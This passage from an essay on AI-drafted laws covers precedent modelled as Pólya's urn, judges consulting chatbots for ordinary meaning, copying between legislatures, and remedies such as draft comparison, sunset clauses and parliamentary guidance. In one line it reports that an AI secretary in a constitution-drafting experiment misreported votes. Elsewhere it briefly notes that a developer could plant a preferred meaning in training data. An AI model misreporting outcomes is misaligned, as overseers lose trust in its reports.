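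In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) illustrates this kind of reinforcement with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

For the gun in the boot, the urn starts with one ball for "innocent" and one for "guilty", and each ruling adds a ball for the reading the court adopts. The first ruling is equally likely to go either way. The probability of acquittal rises to 2/3 after one acquittal and 3/4 after two. The chance of three acquittals in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 if each judge tossed a coin. In general, the chance of n acquittals in a row is 1/(n + 1) with the urn and 1/2ⁿ with the coin.

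| Acquittals in a row | Chance with the urn | Chance with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Over many rulings the share of acquittals settles at a level that can be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent and does not depend on which reading is better. The reading that wins the first case ends up with the majority in three runs out of four, whereas the hundredth ruling changes the mix of balls by less than one percentage point.

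Clear wording weakens the effect. If the definition strongly favoured acquittal, the urn might start with nine balls for acquittal and one for conviction. A single conviction would then raise the chance of the next one only from 10 to 18 per cent. With a careless definition like ChatGPT's, later rulings depend more on which case happens to come first.

### Where courts differ from an urn

Real judges seldom start out equally likely to rule either way. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had already held, by five votes to four, that a drug dealer "carries" a gun locked in the boot of his car. The federal statute in that case didn't define carrying, so the decision would not bind a state judge who had to apply ChatGPT's list, but it would make that judge slightly more likely to find the defendant guilty.

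Judges also listen to arguments, and a good one can outweigh a series of precedents. They can also find a third answer, for example that a gun in the boot counts only if the driver has the key with him. When a state's highest court rules, it binds all the lower courts at once and rules out the competing reading. The same court can restore that reading later by overruling itself.

The parties decide which disputes reach a judge. After a few convictions, drivers may plead guilty instead of appealing, so a reading can become settled after very few rulings. Pierson warns that the urn is a special case, because the probability of drawing a colour exactly matches that colour's share of the balls. He thinks many real processes are probably closer to one with only two possible end states. That seems right for the gun in the boot, where courts will presumably settle on one reading.

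How strongly precedent constrains judges is disputed. *When Common Law Ages* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed four million US court decisions from 1800 to 2000 and measured how far each one broke from established patterns of citation. Such breaks became rarer over time, which the paper attributes partly to the volume of precedent. But a judge can cite the usual cases and still reach an unusual result, so citations are an imperfect measure of constraint.

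On the other side, Lindquist and Cross (2018) cite the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who concluded that precedent provides "virtually no guide" to the decisions of the US Supreme Court and found that justices who had dissented from a precedent did not follow it later. Precedent can still constrain lower courts, because trial judges have to follow higher courts, while the Supreme Court has no court above it and mostly picks hard cases. Most disputes over an AI-drafted ordinance or state law would stay in the lower courts, where reinforcement is probably stronger.

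Precedent can also hide the need for change. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, which arguably makes them less likely to notice that conditions have changed. For example, a judge who convicts a driver in 2046 because another judge did so in 2027 does not have to ask whether the rule still makes sense.

Hathaway concluded that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is especially harmful. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, replied that case-by-case law stays open to new facts and gradually extends protection to people it used to neglect. He did not use the usual defence of precedent, which is that people rely on it, because he argued that reliance on something questionable does not justify keeping it. By the same reasoning, if a security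 company has built its business on an exemption nobody requested, that does not justify keeping the exemption.

### Why the US Supreme Court leaves its misreadings to Congress

American courts are less willing to overrule their readings of statutes than their readings of the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that lets children shoot foam string from their palms like Spider-Man. Marvel bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3 per cent of future sales, with no end date. Marvel then came across *Brulotte*, a 1964 decision that interpreted the patent laws as forbidding royalties for using an invention after its patent expires. The patent expired in 2010, and Kimble asked the Court to overrule *Brulotte*.

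Six of the nine justices refused to overrule the precedent even though, according to *Property and Contract at a Legal Acme* (Golden, 2015), they conceded that a "broad scholarly consensus" criticised the rule on economic grounds. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that error alone is never enough to overrule a precedent, because correct decisions don't need stare decisis to protect them. The Court also requires a "special justification", and it is stricter when the precedent interprets a statute, because critics can ask Congress to correct any misreading with an ordinary bill. Amending the Constitution takes two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states, so if the Court doesn't correct its own constitutional mistakes, probably nobody will.

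Kagan also argued that people rely on settled rules when they make contracts. That is generally a good reason, but it is weak here because neither Kimble nor Marvel knew about *Brulotte* when they made their deal.

Another of her reasons was that overruling *Brulotte* might have threatened the web of decisions it belonged to. Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* makes the same point about legal systems generally, that the scope for change depends on how many parts of the law rest on a given approach. By that standard, a court would find Porto Alegre's rule on stolen meters fairly easy to reinterpret, and a definition of "tenant" that forty other sections use much harder.

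In an older dispute, the Court waited decades for Congress to act. In 1922 it had held that professional baseball was exempt from the federal antitrust laws. Curt Flood, an outfielder whose club had traded him without his consent, asked the Court to end the exemption. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) the Court admitted that the exemption was an anomaly, since other professional sports had none, but kept it and left the matter to Congress. Congress did not end it for major league players' employment until 1998.

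### What a legislature's silence means

In both cases the Court treated Congress's inaction as a reason to keep the old reading. Congress had even rejected bills to replace the *Brulotte* rule with a more flexible one. Roche (2017), in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC*, agrees with the majority because Congress had left the reading unchanged for over half a century. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. According to the New York Times, he called *Brulotte* "a bald act of policy making" and had little hope that Congress would correct it, since "passing legislation is no easy task".

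Alito has the stronger argument on this point. In the late-fee example from the previous section, most members wanted $50, but the two who could block a bill wanted $35 and $65. Suppose the statute had capped the fee at a "reasonable" amount and a court had decided that this meant $60. The legislature could not have changed that figure, or any other between $35 and $65, so we could infer almost nothing from its silence about which figure its members preferred. They might also never have heard of the ruling.

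Congress sometimes overrides the Court. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge studied overrides from 1967 to 2011 and found that they were common in the 1990s and much rarer after 1998. This decline weakens the argument that critics can simply go to Congress.

Courts and legislatures can therefore each leave a choice to the other. If a state's highest court reads ChatGPT's definition to cover guns in car boots and the legislature does nothing for ten years, a later court may treat that inaction as approval. Drivers would then go to prison under a rule that no elected official had considered. This sequence is hypothetical for an AI-drafted clause, but each step is ordinary for statutes that people wrote.

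### Precedent in Brazil and other civil-law countries

In civil-law systems, such as those of continental Europe and Latin America, codes and statutes are traditionally the main source of law, and a single court decision does not bind other judges. A long line of similar decisions still carries weight. Porto Alegre's council lawyers, for instance, cited three court decisions on who was responsible for a stolen water meter.

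Brazil has moved some way towards binding precedent. Since 2004 its constitution has let the Federal Supreme Court issue short statements that bind all other courts on constitutional questions. The civil procedure code of 2015 added more kinds of decisions that judges must follow. For example, when many people bring the same claim, a state court can decide a test case, and its answer binds the judges in that state.

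If one Porto Alegre household persuaded a judge that living without a front gate is not negligent, the next judge could disagree. Reinforcement would be weak, and which case happened to come first would matter less than in an American state. But if the water department accused hundreds of households of negligence, the state court could use one case to settle the question for all of them. In the urn model, most Brazilian decisions add less than a full ball, while a few determine the colour of every later draw.

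### A clause that nobody intended

Many judges and legal philosophers hold that interpreting a law means finding out what its makers meant. This view is hard to apply if a language model wrote the clause and nobody who voted for it had an opinion on the point in question.

Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three intentions a lawmaker can have: to make a law, to produce a particular text with particular content, and to change how people behave. When Rosário typed his prompt, he intended to make a law and to change behavior. On their account, he did not intend the particular text and content, because ChatGPT supplied the content. That is a little too sweeping, since he noticed the relief from water bills and decided to keep it. Their account fits the 30-day deadline better.

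The philosopher Joseph Raz held that legislators make law by expressing an intention to do so, and that interpreters must look for that intention. Larry Alexander, a legal theorist, went further and argued that a text has no meaning without an author who meant something. If a language model has no intentions, these views imply that either the user's intention stands behind the model's text, or parts of Porto Alegre's ordinance are not law and no judge can interpret them. Rabanos and Spaić reject the first option for content the user never thought of. Since the ordinance is plainly in force, they conclude that law does not need an author's intention.

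They draw on three lines of thought:

- People can give an object its function by using it, whatever its maker had in mind, as when someone uses a stone to hold a door open. A text can become law in the same way if a community treats it as law.
- The legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona held that legal rules don't express anyone's will. They work because officials have followed a procedure and labelled the result "law", which people have learned to obey.
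- Francesca Poggi accepts that legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and to treat whatever comes out of it as law. Readers then assume that the text expresses a rule, and they work out which one.

Rabanos and Spaić end with a thought experiment. A tribe finds a book of rules, votes to live by it and uses it to settle disputes. Then one member discovers that a thousand cats wrote the book by jumping on typewriters, while a man collected whatever looked sensible. He declares that the tribe has no law. By their argument he is wrong, because the tribe still uses the book as law.

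The story contains more intention than it seems to, because the man chose which pages to keep and the tribe voted to adopt them. Porto Alegre's councillors voted too. Someone who believes that law needs an intention can accept everything in the example and reply that adopting a text is the intention that counts. A Massachusetts bill drafted with ChatGPT's help had a section attributing any errors to its human authors and not to the model. People can still dispute how to read a clause whose content the adopters never considered.

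Suppose a thief in Porto Alegre steals a household's water meter but leaves the water running, and the household fills a swimming pool before the department replaces the meter on day 40. A judge who follows the wording will find that the household owes nothing, because the department missed its deadline.

A judge looking for the law's purpose can ask what a reasonable council would have been trying to achieve, and conclude that the relief was for people who had lost their water supply. Rabanos and Spaić accept that imagining a perfectly rational legislator may help an interpreter, but deny that doing so can make the text law. Poggi is more sceptical, because there may be no single answer to what a legislature would have wanted. In this case, some councillors might have thought that a department which takes 40 days deserves to pay for the pool.

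The judge could also consult the statement of reasons, which assumes that a theft leaves people without drinking water, but ChatGPT wrote that statement too. She would be using one part of a model's output to interpret another while believing she had found the council's purpose.

Judges have always had to apply clauses that most legislators never read, and a clause written by a lobbyist poses much the same problem as one written by AI. Judges can sometimes resolve an error by reading the rest of the law. When a typo threatened the Affordable Care Act, the Supreme Court compared a few words with the plan of the whole statute. That method works for errors that clash with the plan, but it wouldn't reveal that nobody chose an ordinance's 30-day deadline, because a 15-day deadline would fit the rest of the ordinance just as well.

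### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

Courts usually give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning, and judges have long looked beyond the statute to find it. In *Muscarello*, Justice Stephen Breyer consulted dictionaries and searched newspaper databases for sentences about carrying guns in vehicles.

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT in 2024 for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, was a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered a man who had installed a trampoline in a garden. ChatGPT replied that landscaping means altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. Newsom presented the exchange as an experiment in a separate opinion. It did not affect the result, because the court decided the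 case on another ground.

Newsom saw several advantages in consulting language models. They are trained on vast amounts of everyday writing, they can take context into account, and anyone can use them. Judges who consult dictionaries rarely explain how they chose among the definitions, whereas Newsom published his questions and the models' answers. Surveys of ordinary people might be better evidence than dictionaries or models, but judges can't run one for every disputed word.

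He also saw problems. Models learn little from people who seldom write online. In parts of the United States a "toboggan" is a knitted hat, but ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. Lawyers could try many prompts and show the court the one that gave the answer they wanted. A company might try to plant its preferred meaning in a model's training data, and AI developers may be parties to lawsuits. Corbo thinks the size of the training data makes such manipulation very difficult. That argument is somewhat reassuring about outsiders, but less so about a developer that controls the training.

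Later in 2024 Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, asking three models ten times each whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. The answers varied slightly in wording but had a common core. In 2025 a dissenting judge in Washington, DC, used ChatGPT as evidence of common knowledge about the danger to a dog in a hot car. These are separate opinions by individual judges, and they do not show that chatbots have changed the outcome of many cases.

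This, like Kent Roe's habit of asking Grok the same thing ten times, tests only whether a model is consistent. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say that a gun in a locked boot is not being carried, and 40 per cent would say it is. A judge who asked ten people at random would hear both views more than 99 per cent of the time. If a model gave the majority's answer 95 per cent of the time, a judge who asked it ten times would get only that answer in about 60 per cent of cases. She might conclude that the word has a plain meaning even though people disagree about it.

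Another problem arises if similar models draft laws and help interpret them. Suppose a model writes a definition of "carrying", and a judge asks a similar model whether that definition covers the boot. If the two agree, the judge may take the answer as independent confirmation, although both models were trained on much of the same text. Corbo discusses the general form of this risk, called algorithmic monoculture. Even a system that is more accurate than its alternatives can make decisions worse overall if everyone uses it, because all its users then make the same mistakes. He worries that small errors could build up through precedent.

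This loop is conjecture. Models have drafted laws and judges have asked models what words mean, but none of the judges discussed above was interpreting a clause that a model had drafted. The loop would also have an advantage, because a sponsor could ask a model how a court is likely to read her bill and fix the definition before the vote. Her forecast would be better if judges used similar models, but the meanings that models identify as typical would then carry more weight.

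### Copying from other legislatures

Legislatures copied each other long before AI could draft laws. Comparative lawyers use the term "legal transplant" for a rule that moves from one legal system to another. In 1926, for example, Turkey adopted most of the Swiss civil code. American interest groups write model bills for many states at once. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years, state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law.

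When an American state borrows another state's statute, its courts often presume that the legislature also accepted the readings that the other state's courts had already given it. If those courts had decided that "carrying" covers the boot, a driver in the borrowing state might face the same reading, although no court or legislator there had considered it. Judges can reject the presumption.

AI influenced the choice of a law to copy in one documented case. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that she had used language models to examine how other states protect the data they hold about people, especially when they share it with the federal government or companies. The research drew her attention to a State Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved in such efforts, and introduced a bill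 based on California's law.

In Priestley's case, people made the decisions. She chose the subject, asked an outside group, and says that she always runs her proposals past another person. But the model affected where she looked, and the case shows that AI can spread a value judgment this way even if it drafts none of the bill. It doesn't show that California's law would have stayed in California without the model, because another legislator might have found the same law through a search engine or a colleague.

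If legislators in many states asked similar models similar questions, they might all get the same example. The urn gives a rough idea of how much this depends on how the models choose. Suppose a clause has two versions, A and B, and the first state has just enacted A.

| How the next four states choose | Chance that all four enact A |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 6% |
| Each copies an earlier version with the urn's probabilities | 33% |
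| Each takes whichever version is more common | 100% |

The last row is an extreme case. Models vary in the details they write, as the second run of Rosário's prompt showed, and sponsors change drafts. But a legislator who asks for "the usual rule" is asking for something close to that case. Researchers have measured how alike models' answers are on questionnaires and short writing tasks, but those results don't show whether AI has made enacted laws more alike across jurisdictions. The claim that it will is still a conjecture.

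AI could also help lawmakers depart from past practice. A legislator without staff would need weeks to compare the laws of fifty states, and might settle for the one a neighbouring state passed. She could instead ask a model which states do something unusual and why. Calo's worry that models lead lawmakers to conform to past practice applies mainly to those who accept a model's first answer.

### How enacted text returns to the models

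A language model that searches the web may find a law soon after publication and quote it to users. Developers may also include the law in the text used to train later models. In either case, the model may have no sign that an earlier model wrote the clause, since Porto Alegre's law looks like any other ordinance.

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, argues that statutes are the best record of what citizens collectively value, so AI systems could learn human values from them. He considers statutes better than polls, which cover only prominent issues and depend heavily on wording. But if AI influences the law in ways that citizens did not intend, later systems will learn partly from earlier systems rather than from citizens. He describes the danger as a possible slow drift, and doesn't assume that any AI has goals of its own.

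Nay's experiment tested a different step, the lobbying of legislators. He asked an OpenAI model from late 2022 whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always answering "no". For the relevant bills, it also wrote letters asking the sponsors for changes. This is evidence that models could take part in lobbying, and newer ones would surely do it much better, but not that AI-influenced law has changed what any model learned.

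His picture of the law is also rather generous. Discriminatory statutes can stay in force for years, as New York's did, and laws that lobbyists wrote may reflect their clients' values more than the public's. A model trained on such laws would learn those values too. AI-written clauses would add to the distortions already in the legal record.

The effect also depends on how many laws exist on a subject. If a model learns from 1,000 tenancy laws and other models drafted ten of them, those ten have little influence. On a new subject such as deepfakes, there may be only five laws to learn from, so a single AI-drafted law would be a fifth of them.

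AI drafting can narrow the range of rules if the model favours the more common ones, but not if it writes each rule as often as existing laws do. Suppose 60 per cent of existing laws make tenants prove that they paid the rent on time. If a model writes that rule in 60 per cent of its drafts, the share stays at about 60 per cent however many laws it drafts. If it writes the rule in 80 per cent of its drafts, the share rises to 70 per cent once those drafts have replaced half of the old laws. If the next model learns from the resulting laws and writes the rule in 90 per cent of its drafts, the share rises to 80 per cent once its drafts have replaced half of them.

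These numbers are invented, and the drift would slow or stop if sponsors noticed the clause and changed it. The example shows that researchers would have to measure whether models write the most common version of a clause more often than it occurs in existing law.

If a councillor in another Brazilian city now asks a chatbot for a law on stolen water meters, the chatbot may find Porto Alegre's and suggest the same 30-day deadline. Unlike Rosário, she could call Porto Alegre and ask whether 30 days was realistic. But she may take the existing law as a sign that the deadline was realistic, and not ask.

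## Ways to keep value choices open to revision

A councillor in another city would probably hesitate to copy Porto Alegre's 30-day deadline if the ordinance came with a note saying that ChatGPT had supplied the number and nobody had checked it. Lawmakers could attach such a note when they introduce a bill, and they could use other remedies before and after that. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on AI-drafted laws, so most of the evidence comes from laws that people wrote or from experiments with a different purpose.

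### Instructions that settle the main questions

A sponsor could leave the model less to fill in by writing down her answers to the main value questions before any drafting. She could also tell it to put a marked blank wherever those answers don't settle a point. For a law on stolen water meters, half a page would be enough to state whether the law protects tenants, whether careless households pay, how long the department has to replace a meter and what happens to the water bill in the meantime, none of which Rosário addressed in his 49 words.

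This remedy acts at the first step, when a choice enters the draft. Ricaud and Galushko offer some indirect evidence for it. The AI-written constitutions in their experiment mostly protected the vulnerable groups that the brief mentioned and left out the humans it didn't mention. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that whoever convenes such a process has to write human accountability into the brief. The experiment didn't compare short briefs with detailed ones, so it can't show how many unrequested choices a more detailed brief would prevent.

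Written instructions also leave a record that a committee, a judge or a neighbouring state could compare with the law to see which clauses the sponsor asked for.

The sponsor may not know which questions to answer, though a standard checklist like the one the US House drafting office uses would help. Public consultation can also reveal questions. The UK government says its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in about two hours (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked the themes or a sample. From a theme such as "bills are too high", a minister would learn that people care about the price of water, but not who they think should pay for it.

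Drafting instructions fail completely if the sponsor asks a chatbot to write them, because value choices she didn't request then enter through the instructions, where they look like her own decisions.

### Three drafts of the stolen-meter clause

A sponsor can also ask several models for the same clause, or ask one model in several ways, and see where the drafts differ. Suppose a city gives three models the instruction "The water department may not charge households for replacing a stolen meter". The drafts below are invented.

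- **Draft A:** "The department shall replace a stolen meter free of charge within 30 days of the user's report. It shall not charge for water supplied while the meter is missing."
- **Draft B:** "The department shall bear the cost of replacing a stolen meter unless it proves that the owner failed to protect the meter. It shall estimate the water used from the previous twelve months."
- **Draft C:** "A household that reports the theft to the police within 48 hours shall not pay for a new meter, except after a second theft within five years."

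A councillor who saw only one of these might well accept it. Reading all three shows her what the council has to decide:

1. Does the law protect the owner, the user who pays the water bills, or everyone in the household?
2. Does a careless household have to pay, and who has to prove that it was careless?
3. Does a household lose its protection if it doesn't go to the police, or goes on the third day?
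4. Does the department pay again after a second theft?
5. How quickly must the department replace the meter, and what happens if it is late?
6. Who pays for water that nobody measured?

If a household normally uses $40 of water a month and has no meter for two months, it owes nothing under Draft A and about $80 under Draft B. Draft C doesn't mention the water, so the existing billing rules would apply. Draft C's exception for a second theft seems a sensible way to limit the city's costs, but it would mainly burden people who live where thieves are most active.

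None of the drafts covers a thief who smashes a meter and leaves it there, and comparing drafts can't reveal a question that all of them omit. Comparison also works badly when the drafts all come from one model that nearly always makes the same choice. If a model includes a negligence exception 95 per cent of the time, three of its drafts will differ on that point only about 14 per cent of the time. If a second model includes it half the time and a third includes it 20 per cent of the time, comparing one draft from each of the three models will reveal a difference nearly 90 per cent of the time.

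In Ricaud and Galushko's experiment, Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mentioned humans, so a convener who used only the other four models would have seen only six. They suggest combining models so that one covers what another misses, which would take more data and computation. They didn't test this, since each session used only one model.

Having one model argue with itself looks like a weaker substitute. The debates changed the emphasis of the constitutions a little, raising non-discrimination from 4.2 to 6.9 per cent of clauses, but the clauses did not become more novel. Adding the authoritarian Hegemon had no measurable effect on the themes of the final texts, partly because the voting rule meant that one opponent among six voters couldn't defeat a clause.

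A person should compare the drafts, or at least check an AI's comparison against them, because the supposedly neutral secretary in the same experiment misreported some of the votes. The sponsor also shouldn't adopt a provision just because two of the three drafts contain it, since agreement between models is not a reason to make careless households pay.

Comparing drafts affects the first two links, because it exposes a choice before the sponsor files the bill and gives reviewers alternatives to consider. It takes time, since three 20-page drafts make 60 pages to read. An office that can't read them all could compare only the definitions, numbers, exceptions and burdens of proof.

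### Disclosure and a list of unrequested choices

Schneier on Security approves of how Rosário used ChatGPT but argues that he should have told the council before the vote. Disclosure can inform how members review a bill, but alone it shows them only that a model helped, not which clauses to question. It would be even less informative if nearly every bill carried a disclosure.

A list of the choices the AI made without being asked would be more useful. One entry for Porto Alegre might have read: "The 30-day deadline for replacing a meter was not in the instructions. A second draft had no deadline. The sponsor keeps it because the department says it needs three weeks." The reason is invented, but a committee could check such a reason with the department. Later, a judge would know that the council had never discussed the case of a household that filled its swimming pool while its meter was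 missing, and a city that copied the law would know which parts to reconsider.

The list might still leave out the most important choices. If the model that wrote the draft also compiles the list, it may overlook the same things again. A sponsor who has to approve 40 entries may write "keep" next to each one without considering it. If someone other than the sponsor compared the list with her original instructions, they would catch some omissions.

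Disclosure also puts honest sponsors at a disadvantage. Rosário believed that the council wouldn't have voted on his bill if it had known ChatGPT drafted it, and a sponsor who expects the same reaction can say nothing. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a list for every bill, whoever drafted it. The sponsor would then have to account for an exemption whether a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote it, but staff would have much more paperwork.

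### What parliamentary guidance requires

International guidance on AI in parliaments is voluntary. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, published a set of guidelines in December 2024. One of them, *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, asks parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes and to maintain human oversight of AI-assisted lawmaking. It also advises extreme caution about introducing AI into core legislative systems. Its checklists don't include identifying the choices a model has made. In November 2025, the IPU added a framework that parliaments can use to rate their own progress on six levels, from "Initial" to "Leadership" (IPU, 2025).

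The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, published its guidelines in July 2024. A working group of 22 experts developed them, and WFD (2024) also credits comments from parliaments around the world. Fistilis and von Lucke's *AI guidelines for parliaments* presents the guidelines as a framework that each parliament can adapt.

The IPU's latest survey, the World e-Parliament Report of November 2026, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, writes that it recommends that parliaments decide what AI may do before they start using it, have a person review the output, and keep records. Rey objects that the report mostly makes staff responsible and doesn't address whether elected members should answer for their parliament's use of AI. The report acknowledges that accountability "remains largely unaddressed".

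National rules have a similar gap. COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a survey by the conference of EU affairs committees, found that 18 chambers used AI to draft or summarise documents. Poland's lower house adopted binding rules in November 2025, but they cover only its administration's employees. The French Senate has a charter on ethical use, and Spain's parliament wrote guidelines modelled on the IPU's. When COSAC asked about the main risks and challenges, 26 of 33 chambers named accuracy or reliability, and seven named the lack of a formal policy or difficulty adopting one.

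In the European Parliament, staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but members don't have to do so for speeches or amendments, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. Making disclosure binding on members may require changing the Parliament's Rules of Procedure. In 2026, officials reported a surge of AI-written amendments, some citing laws that don't exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, said its lawyers had needed two days to prove that ChatGPT had given one member wrong legal advice.

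He announced that new guidelines were coming "very soon". *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, summarises their three rules: disclose the use of AI, keep sensitive material out of public tools, and verify everything before sharing it. He also said that anyone who reads a new regulation should be able to find out who made the decision. The three rules don't ensure this, because a member could disclose her use of ChatGPT and check every citation without asking why a deadline was 30 days.

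Enforcement is another problem. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which summarises a meeting of officials from 23 parliaments, gives a preliminary figure of 88 per cent for the share of parliaments that use AI and describes much of this use as "informal, undeclared and ungoverned". The officials thought bans rarely worked and preferred to offer staff approved tools. An approved tool could automatically save each prompt and first draft, preserving the kind of record that survives in Porto Alegre. But a sponsor who wanted to hide something could still use a personal account.

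### Sunset clauses and routine renewal

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It acts on the fourth link, resistance to amendment, because the law lapses instead of staying in force if the legislature can't agree.

In the late-fee example, the draft set the maximum fee at $60. Most members wanted $50, but the member who wanted $65 blocked the change. If the law had a five-year sunset clause that brought back the old $90 maximum, the sponsor would regain the original bargaining position when the law expired. The sponsor could then propose a new law at $50, and the member who wants $65 would accept it because she likes $90 even less.

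It would also give power to whoever writes the renewal. If the member who wants $65 chaired the only committee that could propose a renewal, she could propose $65, and the others would accept it rather than go back to $90. If a busy clerk wrote a bill that changed only the expiry date, the fee would stay at $60.

American legislatures often renew laws without reopening their details. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination in voting to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress adopted this requirement for five years and renewed it four times. The last renewal, in 2006, was for 25 years and passed the Senate 98 to 0, but it kept a formula for selecting places that relied on data from 1972 and earlier. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date. The expiry dates had forced Congress to vote on the law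 but not to update the formula, perhaps because members feared that reopening the formula would break up the majority for the law.

Temporary provisions can also become permanent. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended the date briefly and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. By contrast, the ten-year federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. These prominent cases can't show how often legislatures renew obscure clauses. But if senators unanimously renewed a famous law without updating its central formula, a council is unlikely to look closely at a rule on water meters just because it is about to expire.

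Too many sunset clauses would make routine renewal more likely. A legislature that passes 200 laws a year, each with a five-year sunset clause, will have 200 renewals to consider every year from the sixth year on, in addition to its new bills. It could save time by applying the clause only to the listed choices that no one requested. For example, Porto Alegre could make its ban on charging households permanent but let the 30-day deadline expire after three years unless the council voted separately to keep it. The law would then have to state what applies after the three years, because the relief from water bills depends on the deadline.

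### Scheduled review and easier amendment

A scheduled review leaves the law in force but requires a report on how it has worked. Since 2008, British government departments have been expected to send Parliament an assessment of most Acts three to five years after they pass. Departments compare the results with the objectives ministers gave when the bill was going through Parliament. An unrequested clause usually has no stated objective, so a review could judge the Act a success without mentioning the clause. With a list of unrequested choices, reviewers would know which ones to check.

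On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a small unit to help committees evaluate AI-related laws after they take effect. The resolution, described in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. An AI-drafted housing law probably wouldn't count as AI-related, since it would be about housing. The resolution also accepts that AI can help to simplify and evaluate EU legislation, as long as it doesn't replace political responsibility.

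Legislatures can also make laws easier to amend. From 1995 to 2005 the US House had a special calendar for bills that corrected existing laws, but these bills needed a three-fifths majority to pass, so such a calendar wouldn't help a bare majority remove a bad clause. They could instead let a minister change a number by regulation. A housing minister who wants a $50 late fee could then replace the $60 figure without the consent of the member who wants $65, but the next minister might raise the fee to $85. Letting ministers do this removes veto points but gives power to the executive, and the legislature may not easily get that power back.

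### Continuous revision by AI

The UAE's planned system would do the most to make a law's text easy to revise. But such a system needs a measure of success, and the main value judgment could move from the law into the choice of that measure.

Suppose a city uses AI to keep revising its deadline for repairing broken heating. Faster repairs cost landlords more. The system assumes that a deadline of d days costs a landlord a/d dollars per repair, and it counts each day without heating as a loss of w dollars to the tenant. It proposes the deadline with the lowest total cost:

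total cost = a/d + w · d, which is lowest when d = √(a/w)

If a is $900 and w is $100, the best deadline is three days. The landlord then pays $300, and the system counts another $300 for the tenant's three cold days. The table shows how the deadline changes with the price of repairs.

| Landlord's cost of a one-day deadline (a) | Deadline if a cold day counts as $100 | Deadline if a cold day counts as $4 |
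|---|---|---|
| $400 | 2 days | 10 days |
| $900 | 3 days | 15 days |
| $1,600 | 4 days | 20 days |

In the last column, the law could change every few months and still value the harm of a day without heating at $4. If tenants persuaded the council to set a three-day deadline, it would last only until the next revision, when the system would propose 15 days again. To keep the shorter deadline, tenants would have to get the $4 figure changed, and they might not know it exists.

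Whether this makes the value judgment harder to change depends on who can see the figure and who can change it. If the council votes on the figure and publishes it, tenants can argue about a single number instead of dozens of clauses, and changing that number would correct every clause. Tenants would have less influence than they have over an ordinary statute if a contractor's staff set the figure as a technical parameter.

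WAM reports that the UAE's white paper sets out a process for proposing, testing and deploying new uses of AI, and that AI's output must be consistent with constitutional principles. Marie Chowdhry told Pinsent Masons that the white paper suggests plans for audit trails, ethics reviews and kill switches. Officials have also promised "interactive platforms" where residents can comment on legislation. A kill switch would stop a faulty system, but it wouldn't change how much a cold day counts. An audit trail would help more if it recorded who set that figure and which alternatives they rejected. The comment platforms could be useful if residents can discuss the metrics as well as the proposed amendments.

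The officials at the IPU's meeting distinguished between promising human oversight and building it into working procedures. They said that before a parliament starts using an AI agent, it should decide who will supervise the agent, how, and at which points. The UAE's promise of human decisions at every critical point leaves these details to be specified. The meeting also heard from a parliament whose supplier had switched off its AI model, which forced staff to find and test a replacement at short notice. If that happened to a system that continuously revised the law, the new model might weigh tenants' interests differently without any official having decided that it should.

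Faster correction still has a good case behind it. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a flaw in gambling legislation. Stokel-Walker reports that the flaw let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month, so finding it six months sooner would have saved about €12 million. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. But this was a drafting error that presumably nobody outside the casinos wanted to keep, whereas quickly correcting a contested value judgment gives one side of the dispute a quick win.

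Ohio has used AI for larger revisions. The state began applying it to its administrative code in 2020, and Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, claimed it had helped remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Like Virginia's target, this figure measures how much text the state deleted, not whether the deleted rules had protected anyone.

### Choices that should be hard to change

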